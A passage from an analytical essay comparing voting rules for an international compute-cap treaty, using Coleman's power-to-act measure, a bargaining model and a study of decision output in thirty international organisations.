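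| Rule | Chance of passing, independent coin tosses | United States and China always opposed | Bloc of eight led by the United States | Each state 90% likely to vote yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 0.003% | 0 | 0.4% | 21% |
| Simple majority | 50% | 50% | 50% | Nearly 100% |
| Two thirds | 15% | 13% | 47% | 99.8% |
| Double majority | 10% | 7% | 47% | 95% |
| Two thirds, two vetoes | 7% | 0 | 25% | 81% |
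| Two-state council | 25% | 0 | 25% | 81% |
| Compute weights, China at 12% | 25% | 0.6% | 34% | 89% |
| Compute weights, China at 16% | 25% | 0 | 25% | 81% |

The ranking of the rules changes from column to column. If each state votes by coin toss, the two-state council passes the cut more often than the two-thirds rule does. Once each state is more than about 58 per cent likely to vote yes, the two-thirds rule passes it more often, because a large body can pass the cut despite a few refusals, while the council needs both votes. So Coleman's numbers favour the small council mainly when support for cuts is weak.

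The bloc raises the chance of passing from 15 to 47 per cent under two thirds and from 10 to 47 per cent under the double majority, with no change to the treaty. Under a simple majority the chance stays at 50 per cent, but the bloc's eight members now decide every vote and the other seven, including China, have no influence. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, make the general point that a pact to vote together in effect replaces the treaty's voting rule with another. For China, the choice of the other two leading states would therefore matter more than the percentages.

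### Bargaining and the choice of proposal

Coleman's count also takes the proposal as given, whereas a real technical body chooses what to propose, and members can negotiate over it. Suppose the United States would accept dividing the cap by at most 1.5, China by at most 2, the other two leading states by at most 3, and the eleven others by at most 6. Halving the cap then fails under every rule that lets the United States block alone. But if the technical body knew these limits, it could propose a smaller cut that would pass.

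| Rule | Deepest cut that passes | How loose the cap remains if it was six times too high |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority, two thirds | Divide by 6 | Restored to its original strictness |
| Double majority | Divide by 2 | 3 times |
| Unanimity, two vetoes, two-state council, compute weights | Divide by 1.5 | 4 times |

With a well-informed proposer, every vote succeeds and the rules differ only in the size of the cut. The double majority result depends on China, because it is the third most willing of the four leading states. If the technical body underestimated how large a cut China would accept, the cut would be smaller than the rule allowed.

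The UN Security Council's record of decisions differs greatly from what Coleman's measure would suggest. Coleman judged that its rules left it "nearly immobilized originally" and that enlargement weakened it further. By his method, its power to act was 2.8 per cent when it had eleven members and needed seven votes, and fell to 2.6 per cent in 1966, when it grew to fifteen members and needed nine. Yet vetoes have stopped only a small share of its drafts since 2000, partly because sponsors drop those they expect to fail.

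*Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?* (1999) argues more broadly that measures of this kind either ignore what the voters want or include it in ways that give unstable results, and that they cannot account for who controls the agenda. That is a strong reason not to read 0.151 or 0.25 as a forecast. It is a weaker objection to using the measure for a treaty that might last decades, because the drafters have to choose a rule without knowing what the members will want in 2040.

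### What thirty organisations decided

In *Decision-making in international organizations*, Sommerer, Squatrito and colleagues (2022) studied whether majority voting makes real organisations more productive. They counted the decisions that the main bodies of thirty organisations adopted each year from 1980 to 2011. Half the organisations were global and half regional. The sample included the EU, the UN Security Council, the IMF and the International Whaling Commission.

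The researchers compared each organisation's output with its own past, because raw totals would mostly have reflected workload. The EU adopts hundreds of decisions a year and the whaling commission about a dozen. The short-term index compares a year's output with the previous three years, and the long-term index compares it with all earlier years. A value of 1 means no change. To measure voting rules, the researchers used an existing score for "pooling", which rises as an organisation lets majorities decide instead of giving each state a veto. The score also reflects whether decisions bind members and whether they need ratification.

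The analysis covered 579 yearly observations and controlled for differences between organisations and for events that affected all of them in a given year. It also controlled for staff numbers, membership, the range of subjects covered and how similarly members voted in the UN General Assembly.

| Measure | Effect of one point more pooling | Standard error | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
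| Long-term output | +0.561 | 0.239 | Yes, at the 5 per cent level |
| Short-term output | +0.267 | 0.286 | No |

No organisation's pooling score changes by a whole point. An increase from 0.12 (the 25th percentile of the sample) to 0.37 (the 75th) was associated with a rise of 0.14 in the long-term index. The index uses logarithms, so this does not mean 14 per cent more decisions. The Lisbon Treaty raised the EU's pooling score from 0.22 to 0.27, and the EU's long-term index rose by 0.04 between 2010 and 2011, which corresponds to about 120 decisions.

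This modestly supports the view that majority voting helps a body act. The long-term effect lost statistical significance when the researchers removed either the controls for particular years or the controls for particular organisations. States may also adopt majority voting because they already agree more, in which case the agreement explains part of the extra output. The study also counts decisions without weighing them by importance, so a minor resolution counts as much as a deep cut in a limit would. Sommerer and colleagues acknowledge that an organisation adopting fewer decisions might be putting more into each one.

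The number of members had no clear effect on output. Coleman's measure implies a large effect, because doubling a body from fifteen members to thirty under a two-thirds rule cuts its power to act from 15 to 5 per cent. The difference is consistent with the objection that governments do not vote as if by tossing coins, although the study could only compare each organisation with itself as it grew.

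Organisations that gave more authority to independent bodies tended to produce less. A rise in the delegation score from 0.08 to 0.25 went with a fall in the short-term index from 1.14 to 1.02. Sommerer and colleagues suggest that this is because members spend time and effort supervising the independent body. When they split delegation into its parts, the short-term fall was linked to letting such bodies set the agenda, which is the job a compute treaty would give its technical staff. But if those staff could change the cap themselves, members would need to make fewer decisions, and a fall in the number of votes would not matter.

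The study also found that when organisations changed their rules, extending majority voting raised short-term output only where members already used it widely. The estimated effect turns from negative to positive at a pooling score of about 0.36, and most of the sample scored lower. The African Union, which already voted by majority on many matters, gained from a reform in 2004. In the Arab Maghreb Union, which worked mainly by consensus, the estimated effect of a 1991 reform was negative. Few organisations made such changes, so the estimate is rough, but it suggests that drafters who plan to start with consensus and switch to majority voting later risk lowering the body's output in the short term.
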